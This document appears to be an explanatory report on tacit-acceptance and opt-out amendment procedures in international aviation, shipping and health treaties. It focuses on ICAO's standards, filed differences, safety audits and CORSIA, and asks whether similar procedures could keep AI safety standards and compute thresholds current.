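# Opt-out and tacit-acceptance rulemaking in aviation, shipping and health, and whether it could keep AI safety standards current

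## Why technical treaties go out of date, and what opt-out procedures change

Many treaties contain technical rules, such as what lifesaving equipment a ship must carry, what a pilot has to know before flying passengers, and which disease outbreaks a government must report. The equipment and science behind these rules usually change faster than governments amend treaties. Some international bodies therefore let a majority adopt a new rule, which then binds every state that has not objected by a deadline. Three UN agencies have used versions of this procedure for decades. A newer question is whether it could also keep international AI safety standards up to date.

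The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Its Council, a body of elected member states, adopts Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) on aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control. A state whose rules differ from a standard notifies ICAO.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which came into existence in 1958, is responsible for more than 50 conventions and agreements, according to its introductory guide, *Conventions*. The best known are SOLAS, on safety of life at sea, and MARPOL, on pollution from ships. Amendments to the technical parts of both take effect on a set date unless enough states object.

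The World Health Organization (WHO) oversees the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health threats that cross borders. Its assembly of member states adopts changes to the rules, and each state then has a fixed period to opt out of a change.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on how states consent. Negotiators draft a text and then adopt it, which settles the wording but does not bind any state. Under Article 9, adoption requires the agreement of every state that helped draw up the text or, at an international conference, the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting.

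After a treaty is adopted, each government decides whether to join. For most large treaties, its representative signs and the state later ratifies, formally confirming its consent. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between the two steps gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws that will give the treaty effect. A state that has signed but not ratified must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object. If the treaty permits, a state may also join with a reservation, a notice that it accepts the treaty except for stated parts.

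The last step is entry into force, when the treaty becomes legally binding on the states that have joined. Most treaties enter into force after a set number of ratifications. If a treaty doesn't specify a condition, it enters into force only once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound, under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

An amendment has to go through the same process as the original treaty. Article 40 of the Vienna Convention gives every party the right to take part in negotiating it. Most of the trouble comes from the rule that the amending agreement "does not bind any State already a party" that chooses not to accept it. Suppose states A and B accept an amendment and C does not. The new text then applies between A and B, while the old text still applies between each of them and C. If D joins later without stating a different intention, it is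 bound by the new text in its dealings with A and B and by the old text in its dealings with C.

When an amendment binds only the states that accept it, the result is untidy for some rules and unworkable for others. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, describes an unworkable case. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child adopted an amendment enlarging the treaty's expert committee from ten members to eighteen. It entered into force in November 2002, but on its terms it bound only the states that had accepted it, so the committee would have had eighteen members for some countries and ten for the rest. The parties avoided this by treating the amendment as binding on all of them. Technical standards tend to fall between the two cases. A ship built to an old standard can still sail, but it calls at the ports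 of countries that have moved to the new one.

These rules apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and that opening exception in Article 40 makes every procedure described below possible.

### Waiting for yes and waiting for no

Many older treaties use explicit acceptance, which means an amendment takes effect only after enough states, often two thirds, have formally accepted it. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then.

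A hypothetical treaty on carrying batteries as cargo has 150 parties. New fire tests show that its packaging limit is too lax, and the delegates adopt a stricter one. Over the next two years, 60 governments formally accept the new limit, ten dislike it, and the other 80 do nothing. Some are waiting for parliamentary time, some have only two officials covering every transport treaty their country has joined, and some handle hardly any batteries.

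If the treaty requires acceptance by two thirds of its 150 parties, the new limit needs 100 acceptances. It has 60, so it does not enter into force, even though only ten governments oppose it. If amendments instead enter into force unless one third of the parties object, blocking the limit would take 50 objections. With only ten, it enters into force on the appointed day and binds the 80 silent governments as well as the 60 that accepted it. Whether it also binds the ten objectors depends on whether the treaty lets them opt out.

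If the number of determined opponents rises to 51, they can defeat the amendment under either rule. Under tacit acceptance they can object together, and under explicit acceptance they can withhold their acceptance, leaving only 99 states to supply the required 100. Switching to tacit acceptance therefore does little to weaken organised opposition, but it means that an amendment no longer fails because governments do nothing, as it can under explicit acceptance when 51 of them are idle.

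Explicit acceptance also gives manufacturers and regulators no date to prepare for, and the number of acceptances required can rise while an amendment waits. If a treaty doesn't specify how to count the two thirds, the UN Secretary-General, who has custody of more than 500 treaties, bases the count on the number of parties at the time of acceptance, according to the United Nations handbook. If 30 more states join the battery treaty during the wait, the threshold rises from 100 to 120. In shipping, IMO notes that amending a convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force had, and that none of the amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough.

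Lawyers disagree about whether silence amounts to real consent, but the Vienna Convention could allow it. Article 11 lets states express consent by any means they have agreed on. Article 20 treats a state's silence as acceptance of another state's reservation if it raises no objection within twelve months, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

### The five choices in any procedure

Tacit acceptance comes in many versions. Whoever drafts an amendment procedure has to settle five matters, and treaties combine the answers freely.

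One choice is who adopts the amendment, and by what majority. The whole membership or a smaller council may adopt it, by consensus, two thirds, three quarters or some other majority. This choice limits what the others can achieve, because treating silence as consent afterwards helps much less if every state can veto the amendment at adoption.

Opt-out procedures also differ in how long governments have to object. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, which has yet to enter into force, allows 90 days for objections once its executive council has recommended a technical change. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances allows eighteen months. A short period keeps rules current but disadvantages governments that need longer to find out what a rule would require of them.

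Drafters must also decide what a government's silence means, and it can mean different things at different stages. Under the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, a proposed change to the annex counts as adopted unless one third of the parties object within 180 days. The change then needs 22 ratifications to enter into force, and it binds only the states that ratify, so a government that stays silent in effect accepts the wording without being bound by it.

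Procedures also differ in their collective block, the number or weight of objecting states that stops an amendment for everyone. One objection may be enough. For technical appendices to its treaties, the Council of Europe has used a threshold of one third of the parties. IMO's conventions also count the objecting states' merchant tonnage, so a few states with large fleets can matter more than many states without them.

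An opt-out frees a single state from a new rule, wholly or partly, while the rule binds the others. It is easy to confuse with a collective block because the same letter of objection can serve either purpose, depending on the treaty. An objection under the Psychotropic Substances convention stops the amendment from taking effect automatically for anyone, while one under the annex procedure of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change releases only the state that sent it. The table sets out four procedures that the United Nations handbook reproduces.

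| Procedure | Who adopts | Deadline | Silence counts as | Blocks it for everyone | One state alone may |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Charter | Two thirds of the General Assembly's members | None | No | Too few ratifications, or the lack of one from any permanent member of the Security Council | Do nothing: once in force, the amendment binds all members |
| Protocol on trafficking in persons (2000) | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds of parties present and voting | None | No | Nothing after adoption | Stay out by not ratifying |
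| Convention on Psychotropic Substances (1971) | No vote on this route; the proposal circulates to all parties | 18 months | Yes | Rejection by one party, after which a conference may follow | Block automatic entry into force for all |
| Kyoto Protocol, annexes other than A and B | Consensus if possible, otherwise three quarters of parties present and voting | 6 months | Yes | Nothing after adoption | Opt out by written notice |

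### How common simplified amendment is

The fullest count of amendment procedures comes from environmental law. In *Treaty amendment procedures*, Bélanger and Morin examined 691 multilateral environmental agreements and found that 335 had at least one amendment rule of their own. The other 356 follow the Vienna default. The 335 agreements contain 491 procedures, because a treaty often has one for its main text and another for its annexes. Bélanger and Morin sorted the procedures by how much control each leaves to a single state.

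| Type | What one unwilling state can do | Procedures | Share | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Majority | Keep itself out, but not stop the others | 193 | 39.3% | 38 | 2.75 |
| Hard Veto | Stop the amendment for everyone | 166 | 33.8% | 8 | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Stop adoption; after that, only keep itself out | 100 | 20.4% | 13 | 0.62 |
| Hard Majority | Neither: it accepts the change or leaves the treaty | 30 | 6.1% | 30 | 1.40 |

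Two procedures were worded too unclearly to classify. Soft Majority is the largest group, but the two veto types together make up 54.2 percent, so most procedures still let one government stop an amendment. The veto procedures are concentrated in small treaties, where unanimity is easier to reach.

Soft Majority also covers more than opting out. It includes the UN climate convention, where three quarters of the parties can adopt an amendment that then binds only the states that ratify it. Adding up the cells of Bélanger and Morin's detailed table in which an amendment binds every party that fails to object gives 74 procedures, about 15 percent of the total. Of these, 69 apply only to annexes. Negotiators therefore treat silence as consent almost only for lists, limits and technical schedules.

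Treaties with Soft Majority procedures have been amended far more often than treaties with no amendment procedure, which average 0.10 amendments each. The procedure itself probably explains only part of this gap, because negotiators who expect frequent changes have good reason to choose an easy way of making them. Procedures have not become more flexible over time, as the median signing date is 1993 or 1994 for all four types.

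In the survey, agreements that include the United States or Russia tend towards the Hard Veto. Those that include China tend towards the Soft Majority, partly because China has signed fewer agreements and favours large ones, where the Soft Majority is common anyway.

Letting states decline amendments splits a treaty into versions. Parties to the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants had added 20 substances to its original 12 by the time of the survey. Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven. Even a few opt-outs can leave the old rule in force between many pairs of states. Six states form 15 pairs, and if two states opt out, nine pairs remain under the old rule.

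The shares above are for environmental agreements. Neither the Chicago Convention nor the IHR is one, so we can't assume the same shares apply to aviation or health.

### Why the question arises for AI

Safety rules for AI contain test methods and numbers that age quickly. Many of these rules concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability any developer has reached at the time, so the models covered change with each round of releases. A rule may identify them by a compute threshold, which is a set number of calculations used in training, but such a number can go stale within a year or two. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train, including some that advanced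 the frontier. A treaty that had fixed its threshold at that figure to catch the most capable models would have missed those. Tests can also go out of date. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete, and *My picture of the present in AI* reports that the older version of this test has mostly saturated, meaning that the best systems now exceed the range it can measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index combining many capability tests rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Aust warns in *Amendment* that amending a treaty with 190 or so parties can be as hard as making it was.

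## How ICAO adopts aviation standards and lets states file differences

ICAO uses explicit acceptance for its treaty and tacit acceptance for its technical rules. A change to the Chicago Convention needs two thirds of the votes in the Assembly, where all 193 member states are represented. At least two thirds of the members must then ratify it, and under Article 94 it binds only those that do. The technical rules are in the convention's 19 annexes, which the Council can change without ratification by member states. ICAO says it manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices (SARPs).

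### The articles that set the procedure

Article 37 of the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* commits each state to help secure the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in aviation rules, and ICAO adopts and amends standards for this purpose. The word "practicable" allows for states that cannot match the common rule.

Article 54 lists the duties of the Council, whose 36 member states serve three-year terms. Paragraph (l) requires the Council to adopt SARPs and designate them as annexes "for convenience". Paragraph (m) requires it to consider amendments from the Air Navigation Commission, nineteen people with technical qualifications in aviation. The Commission gets most of its drafts from panels of experts sent by governments and international organisations, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a guide from the International Federation of Air Traffic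 Controllers' Associations (IFATCA).

Under Article 90, adopting a standard takes two thirds of the Council, or 24 of its 36 members. ICAO then sends the text to every member state. It takes effect within three months, or after any longer period the Council sets, unless a majority of all members (97 of 193) register their disapproval. Twenty-four governments can therefore adopt a standard for all members, and blocking it takes about four times as many.

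ICAO's Assembly has asked the Council to give states a full three months to disapprove an amendment, and in practice they get about four. For example, ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 41 to Annex 6 Part II* (2024), a letter announcing new rules for private and business flying, lists 18 March as the date of the Council's vote and 22 July as the date the amendment would take effect. A majority of states could also have disapproved one part of the amendment and let the rest take effect.

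The opt-out is in Article 38. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard in all respects, or that thinks it necessary to keep different rules, must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between its own practice and the standard. The Council then informs the other states. The state needs no one's approval to file a difference. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has sixty days from adoption to give notice or to tell ICAO what it proposes to do.

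For the 2024 amendment to Annex 6, that sixty-day deadline fell on 17 May, two months before the new text took effect. Even large administrations find the pace difficult. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)545* (2022) reproduces part of a proposed EU decision, which says that late documents, ICAO's deadlines and the number of differences due each year made it hard to agree a common position in time. The proposed remedy was to agree guiding principles that would cover several years of ICAO decisions.

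### From proposal to compliance

Foreign inspectors may ask to see the licences of pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff, and until recently ICAO's rules assumed these were paper documents or plastic cards. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2022), ICAO's secretariat studied electronic licences after recommendations from the Assembly's 2016 session. It concluded that states could issue them as an option, provided this did not place an undue burden on the states that would have to check them. A task force drafted the amended rules.

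In 2020 ICAO sent the draft to its members in a State letter, its usual form of consultation. Assembly policy is that governments should have at least three months to reply. The Air Navigation Commission normally reviews a draft before the letter goes out and again after the replies come in. Many EU governments saw advantages in a licence on a mobile screen and no particular drawback.

The Council adopted the amendment in the first half of 2022, and the new rules applied from 3 November that year. By then six years had passed since the Assembly's recommendations and about two since the State letter. This was slow by ICAO's standards, as it says adoption typically takes two years from the first proposal. A change to Annex 17, on security, went faster. A panel of security experts met from 31 May to 4 June 2021 to review the annex. ICAO's *Aviation Security* (2022), which contains the resulting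 amendment, replaced all earlier editions of the annex on 18 November 2022, less than eighteen months after the meeting.

Each amendment has two dates after its adoption. On the effective date, ICAO's term for entry into force, the period for disapproval ends and the text becomes part of the annex. From the applicability date, states should apply it. The table shows both dates for three texts, two of them from the list of past amendments in ICAO's *The Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air* (2011).

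| Text | Adopted | Effective | Applicable | Adoption to applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 18 (dangerous goods), first edition | 26 June 1981 | 1 January 1983 | 1 January 1984 | 30 months |
| Annex 18, Amendment 8 | 16 February 2005 | 11 July 2005 | 24 November 2005 | 9 months |
| Annex 6 Part II (private and business flying), Amendment 41 | 18 March 2024 | 22 July 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 8 months |

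The first edition took longest because states had to introduce a whole set of rules. Amendments since then have followed a regular schedule. The Council adopted all four amendments to Annex 18 from 1999 to 2005 in February or March, and they took effect in July and applied from November. The 2024 amendment to Annex 6 followed the same months.

The months between the two dates give governments time to change their own law, which is what airlines and pilots have to obey. The amount of work varies. The European Commission expected the electronic licences to require changes to two EU regulations. EU law already matched another 2022 requirement, that new airliners carry a system that warns the crew when they risk running off the end of the runway. Where the work is heavier, the Council can set a later date for part of an amendment. The Commission expected new rules on aircraft registration to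 apply from 2 November 2023, except for those on the certificate of registration, which would apply from 26 November 2026.

A treaty usually takes much longer. In *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee*, Piera Valdés puts the normal time for completing an international instrument at five to ten years. The quickest treaty ever negotiated at ICAO requires manufacturers to mark plastic explosives so that detectors can find them. States adopted it on 1 March 1991, just over two years after the December 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie that prompted it, but it did not enter into force until 21 June 1998. A typical annex amendment takes about as long to prepare as that treaty did, but enters into force about four months after adoption instead of seven years. Tacit acceptance therefore saves time mostly after the text is finished.

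### Standards and recommended practices

The annexes contain standards and recommended practices. ICAO defines a standard as a specification whose uniform application is necessary for the safety or regularity of international flying, and states "will conform" to it. Uniform application of a recommended practice is only desirable, and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. Standards are printed in roman type and use the verb "shall", while recommended practices are printed in italics and use "should".

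States must notify ICAO of differences from its standards. ICAO also invites them to report differences from recommended practices when the information matters for safety. Explanatory notes in the annexes create no duty to report.

This lets the Council introduce a requirement gradually. After a review of recent accidents, the 2022 package included a proposal to turn a recommendation on ground proximity warning systems into a standard for small commercial aircraft with six to nine passengers. These systems alert a crew flying too close to the terrain. The same package dealt with life jackets for infants in a note, so a state that ignored that advice did not have to give notice of a difference.

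### Does a standard bind a state that has not objected?

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether ICAO standards bind states. According to the proposed EU decision, standards that have been adopted and are in effect bind every ICAO member within the limits of the convention, in particular Articles 37 and 38. On that reading, a standard binds a state by default, and a state that wants to depart from it has to notify ICAO of the difference.

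By contrast, Abeyratne (2023) argues in *Current Legal Problems in Interpreting International Civil Aviation Law* that the convention empowers the Council to adopt annexes while "taking away any legal obligation" on member states to follow the standards in them.

The convention's text gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether standards bind states. Those who think they do can cite Article 90, which lets a majority of states disapprove a standard, a power that would have little purpose if every state were free to ignore the standard anyway. They can also cite Article 12, under which the rules in force over the high seas are those made under the convention. Their opponents can answer that Article 37 obliges states only to collaborate towards uniformity, and that the Council designates standards as annexes merely "for convenience", which suggests that the annexes are not fully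 part of the treaty. Their best evidence is Article 38, which allows a state to depart from a standard whenever the state itself "deems it necessary".

The disagreement matters most when a state neither complies nor gives notice. The state has then broken both the standard and Article 38 on the EU's reading, but only the duty to notify on Abeyratne's. If the state has notified a difference, its departure from the standard is lawful on both readings, and the other members know about it. The EU's reading better explains the duty to notify, which would be odd if standards were only advice. But even on that reading, a government determined to depart from a standard can do so almost as freely as on Abeyratne's.

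The reaction of other states often restrains such a government. Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A government that adopts weaker rules loses that guarantee, and other countries may turn away its aircraft and pilots.

### Why applicability dates are hard to change

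Once ICAO has published an applicability date, it can change it only by adopting another amendment. The United States and Thailand raised this in *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards*, a working paper for the 2022 ICAO Assembly, and complained that some recent dates "were not achievable from the outset" on a global scale and that ICAO had responded with delays and other improvised fixes.

Their examples included the electronic licences, cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, and equipment that automatically tracks an aircraft in distress. Before operators can comply with standards like the last two, manufacturers have to design and build the equipment, regulators have to write and enforce national rules, and someone has to set up the infrastructure to receive the data. If any step runs late, operators can't comply by the date in the annex. The COVID-19 pandemic made delays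 worse by disrupting supply chains, and in 2020 ICAO took up amendments to Annex 6 to postpone the recorder requirement.

The Assembly's policy is that the Council should amend no annex more than once in a calendar year, so that governments don't have to rewrite national rules constantly. This makes corrections harder still, because fixing a date that turns out to be wrong may have to wait for the next round of amendments.

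The two governments wanted to keep fixed dates, which in their view convey urgency and hold the industry to account. They suggested publishing difficult requirements as recommended practices first and turning them into standards later. They also suggested splitting a broad standard into several narrow ones with staggered dates, and asking states during consultation what each new rule would depend on. These changes would not alter the procedure for moving a date, but fewer dates should need moving.

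### Technical instructions that the Council can change in weeks

ICAO also has rules below the annexes that it can change faster. The best-known example concerns dangerous goods, such as batteries. Annex 18 sets out the broad principles for carrying them by air, and a separate document, the Technical Instructions, contains the details. ICAO issues a new edition of the Technical Instructions every two years, and the Council can amend them between editions by approving an addendum.

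Standard 2.2.1 of Annex 18 makes the Technical Instructions binding on states, so although they are not standards, they "assume the character of Standards", as ICAO puts it. A state that cannot accept their binding status files a difference to Standard 2.2.1. A state that objects only to a particular detail reports a variation, which ICAO prints in the Instructions. Standard 2.2.1 went through the Article 90 procedure as part of the annex, but later changes to the Instructions do not have to, so the Council need not wait for a period of disapproval to end.

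The Council used this route in 2016 to ban lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. Tests had shown that a fire in densely packed batteries could overwhelm an aircraft's cargo fire protection. According to a presentation by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2016), the Council asked the Air Navigation Commission to consider a ban and "much debate ensued". The Commission recommended the ban on 27 January, according to the National Law Review's *International Civil Aviation Organization Bans Bulk Shipments of Lithium Batteries as Cargo* (2016). The Council approved it on 22 February, and it took effect 39 days later, on 1 April.

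ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2016) confirms that the ban and the related safety measures came in two addenda to the 2015–2016 edition, with no amendment to Annex 18. Cargo aircraft could still carry the batteries if they were charged to no more than 30 percent of their rated capacity. Passengers could still bring laptops and phones on board, and shippers could send batteries packed with or inside equipment. The Council meant the ban to last until there was a standard for packaging that could contain a fire, which ICAO then expected by 2018.

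In 2026 the Council moved faster still to restrict power banks. In January 2025 a fire, probably started by a short circuit in a lithium-ion battery in an overhead compartment, had destroyed an aircraft. ICAO's Dangerous Goods Panel analysed the risk at a meeting from 6 to 10 October 2025. On 27 March 2026 the Council limited each passenger to two power banks and prohibited recharging them on board, effective the same day. ICAO's *Amendment to the Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2026), the bulletin explaining the change, is dated 7 April, eleven days after the rules took effect.

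Even so, fourteen months passed between the fire and the rule. Reuters' *UN aviation agency limits use of power banks to two per passenger* reports that South Korea and airlines including the Lufthansa Group had already begun imposing their own restrictions. The faster layer removes the wait after a decision, but experts still have to study the problem and governments have to agree that it needs a rule.

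The faster process also gives states less protection. The Assembly's policy lets the Council act on technical specifications without consulting member states, as long as experts have properly verified and validated the specifications. Governments should then get at least 30 days' notice that the Council intends to approve the material. They cannot collectively block it as they can an annex amendment. Even 97 governments could not have stopped the power-bank limit by registering disapproval, and each would have had to report its own variation instead.

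## How far states follow ICAO standards in practice

Once an ICAO standard applies, a state should either follow it or report how its own practice differs. ICAO's audits have found that most states lack a reliable way of identifying and reporting these differences, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that a state complies.

### What silence after the deadline means

ICAO asks states for two separate replies after it adopts an amendment. For a 2022 amendment to Annex 14, on airports, states had until 18 July to register disapproval and until 3 October, a month before the new rules applied, to report compliance or differences. ICAO said in a workshop presentation (2025) that replying to the first request does not count as replying to the second. A state that does not reply by the first deadline helps bring the standard into force without revealing anything about its own law. If it also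 misses the second deadline, its rules may match the standard or conflict with it, and its officials may not have compared the two.

A task force studied the filing of differences, and the ICAO Council reported the results to the 2013 Assembly in *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. The paper calls the state of reporting "far from satisfactory" but gives no count of the governments that reply and those that stay silent. The closest figure is in ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019), which says audits had found that more than 70 percent of states lacked an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. The share that stayed silent could be lower, because some of those states may still have answered some of ICAO's letters.

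Most of the causes were administrative. Finding a difference takes lawyers and technical staff who can compare national rules with an annex line by line, and 52 percent of audited states had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Amendments came faster than many authorities could process them. Some standards were ambiguous, and translation into a national language could add to the ambiguity. Performance-based standards, which set a result and leave the method to each state, made the comparison even harder.

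ICAO was itself slow to publish differences. It issued them in printed supplements, some of which came out an average of 22 months after the amendment applied, with a range of 8 to 45 months. The study suggested that these delays discouraged governments from reporting on time.

Since 2011 states have been able to file differences online for every annex except Annex 9, on border formalities, and Annex 17, on security. By 2024, 188 of the 193 members had used the system, according to ICAO. That figure does not show how many keep their entries current, and ICAO lists a lack of money and staff for regular updates among the system's problems. Authorities that check their rules more thoroughly will also find more differences, so a long list is not necessarily a bad sign.

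EU members are among the more careful states in reporting differences from ICAO standards, and they report jointly where EU law departs from a standard. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025) covers 26 annex amendments over about two years and ten cases in which EU law differed. EU governments filed two of the ten differences about three weeks after the new ICAO rules began to apply, because the EU's aviation safety agency was late with its rulemaking. Those two differences would end once EU law caught up.

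Other differences are mostly a matter of wording. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)74* (2021) describes an ICAO amendment containing two definitions that EU law lacked, although EU law used the terms with the same meaning. Unlike EU law, the amendment also required private operators to get specific approval for electronic flight bags, the devices that replace paper charts and manuals in the cockpit.

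### What ICAO's safety audits measure

ICAO audits states as well as using what their governments report. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, launched in 1999, checks whether a state can supervise its own airlines, airports and air traffic services. Since 2013 ICAO has combined visits with continuous monitoring of data and documents.

Auditors work through a standard list of questions based on the Chicago Convention, its annexes and ICAO guidance. The list used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not satisfactory and leave out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft manufacturing in a country that has none. The state's score, called effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory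 answers.

This formula gives every question the same weight, so a gap in training records can lower a state's score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO therefore also calculates a separate score from the questions that matter most for operational safety. Both scores measure a government's capacity to oversee aviation, not the percentage of ICAO standards that the country meets.

ICAO announced in July 2026 that the worldwide average had reached 69 percent in 2025. Progress has been slow. The average across 159 states that ICAO tracked from 2014 to 2024 rose from 62.47 percent to 68.67 percent. ICAO also breaks the score down into eight elements of an oversight system. The table shows the average percentages for the world and for two of ICAO's seven regions.

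| Element of oversight | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 | Europe and North Atlantic, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| Government bodies and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | 65.7 | 77.4 |
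| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | 58.4 | 82.8 |
| Inspections and surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | 35.7 | 70.5 |

Average scores on the first five elements, which concern setting up an oversight system, rose by 9.6 points over the decade, compared with 3.7 points for the last three, which concern running it. Western and Central Africa now scores slightly higher than Europe and the North Atlantic on regulations, but about half as high on resolving safety problems. Writing a standard into national law takes far less money and skilled labour than inspecting airlines year after year and making them fix what inspectors find.

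Gaps between individual states are much wider. Anyone can compare countries' results in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. For airports alone, a paper by ICAO (2026) lists Asia-Pacific scores from 100 percent for Singapore to 0.93 percent for Micronesia. Sixteen of the region's 39 listed states and territories scored at least 75 percent, and twelve scored 60 percent or less. ICAO had not audited the airports of another three.

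Many of these scores are old and may not reflect how a country performs today. Micronesia's dates from December 2010, South Korea's from 2008 and Brunei's from 2007. ICAO completed 15 audits in 2025, and at that rate it would need about 13 years to visit every member. Governments can also ask to postpone, and seven of the 26 audits and follow-up visits planned for 2025 did not take place that year for this reason.

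ICAO has a separate warning for urgent problems, the significant safety concern. ICAO (2025) counted nine that were unresolved at the end of 2024. They affected Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

### Why weak oversight costs a country's airlines

A poor audit does not by itself ground a country's aircraft, but other governments may turn them away if the country's rules fall below the minimum that Article 33 sets for recognition.

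The United States and the EU both have regular systems for restricting foreign airlines on safety grounds. The FAA assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards and puts countries whose regulators do not in Category 2. Airlines from those countries may keep their existing US routes but cannot open new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight codes. The EU's Air Safety List names airlines that are banned from flying to the EU or may do so only under restrictions, and it can cover every airline that a country has certified. The European Commission counts the regulation that established the list among the EU laws that reflect ICAO's annexes.

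In June 2015 ICAO published a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines, and the FAA moved the country to Category 2 that December. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new regulator and made airlines that flew abroad requalify for their operating certificates. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade. ICAO audited Thailand again in August and September 2025, and the country's score for airports is now 84.62 percent.

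A country can also improve after a weak audit without being downgraded. Nigeria scored about 70 percent in 2023. Okeke-Korieocha reports that it then analysed the causes of each deficiency and drew up corrective plans, which ICAO validated, and that a regional safety organisation lent it experts. Omobola reported that Nigeria's score rose to 91.45 percent after a follow-up mission in 2026.

These penalties work because an airline needs permission to land in other countries, and few international airlines want to lose access to the United States or the EU. They also give a weak regulator a reason not to report differences, since a report gives foreign governments evidence against its airlines, while an unreported difference may go unnoticed until the next audit. ICAO's 2013 study did not list concealment among the causes of poor reporting, but it proposed a safeguard against misuse of the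 information when it recommended making differences easier to see.

### CORSIA, a climate charge adopted as a technical standard

In October 2016 ICAO's Assembly agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Its rules are in Volume IV of Annex 16, the annex on environmental protection, and have applied since 2019. ICAO adopted them through the same procedure it uses for rules on cockpit equipment, but they require airlines to pay for part of their emissions.

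Airlines offset emissions by buying carbon credits from projects that cut or absorb emissions elsewhere. From 2024 to 2035, they must together offset emissions on the scheme's routes above a baseline of 85 percent of the 2019 level. Each airline must currently offset the same percentage of its own emissions. If airlines emit 500 million tonnes on those routes in a year and the baseline is 425 million, the excess is 75 million tonnes, or 15 percent, so an airline that emitted two million tonnes would have to offset 300,000.

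Under this formula, an airline that hasn't grown since 2019 owes the same fraction as one that has doubled in size. If each airline instead paid for its own growth, expanding carriers, many of them in developing countries, would pay more of the cost. Engineers can test whether a warning system works, but no test can determine how to divide the cost of offsetting. A state that meets safety standards also gains access for its own airlines, while any climate benefit from offsetting reaches every country, including those that don't pay.

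ICAO dealt with the disagreement by, in effect, adding an opt-in to its usual opt-out procedure. States can choose whether to take part in offsetting until the end of 2026. Flights are covered only if the countries at both ends participate, so that airlines competing on the same route face the same rule. From 2027 participation becomes mandatory for states that had a large enough share of international air traffic in 2018. The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

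Participation in CORSIA grew from 88 states in 2021 to 130 in 2026, and ICAO expected 134 in 2027, according to its *CORSIA Newsletter June 2026*. *Potential Implementation Deficit May Reduce CORSIA-Driven Offset Demand* (Streck and Kühme, 2026) reports that China, India and Russia stayed out of the voluntary phases. Their absence matters because CORSIA's offsetting requirements apply only to flights between two participating states. Such flights produced about 60 percent of international aviation emissions in 2021 to 2023, according to *Air Transport Industry's Views on Critical Actions to Ensure Robust Implementation*, which projects that the share will exceed 85 percent from 2027.

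Governments have been far more willing to measure emissions under a common method than to make their airlines pay to offset them. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records that 128 states submitted emissions data that year, covering 99 percent of carbon dioxide from international flights. With coverage that high, large states outside the offsetting scheme must have reported too.

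Even among participants, few have made offsetting compulsory in national law. Streck and Kühme describe the position in May 2026.

| Country or bloc | Position in national law | Consequence for an airline that does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding | €100 for each tonne not covered, public naming and possible operating restrictions |
| New Zealand | Binding since a 2023 amendment | Fines of up to $250,000 |
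| Japan | Binding | Possible loss of its business licence |
| Brazil | Binding | Fines |
| United Kingdom | Draft law; consultation ended in February 2025 | None until the law passes |
| United Arab Emirates | Takes part in the scheme | No fines; the government relies on damage to reputation |
| United States | Takes part, but has no federal law to enforce offsetting | None |

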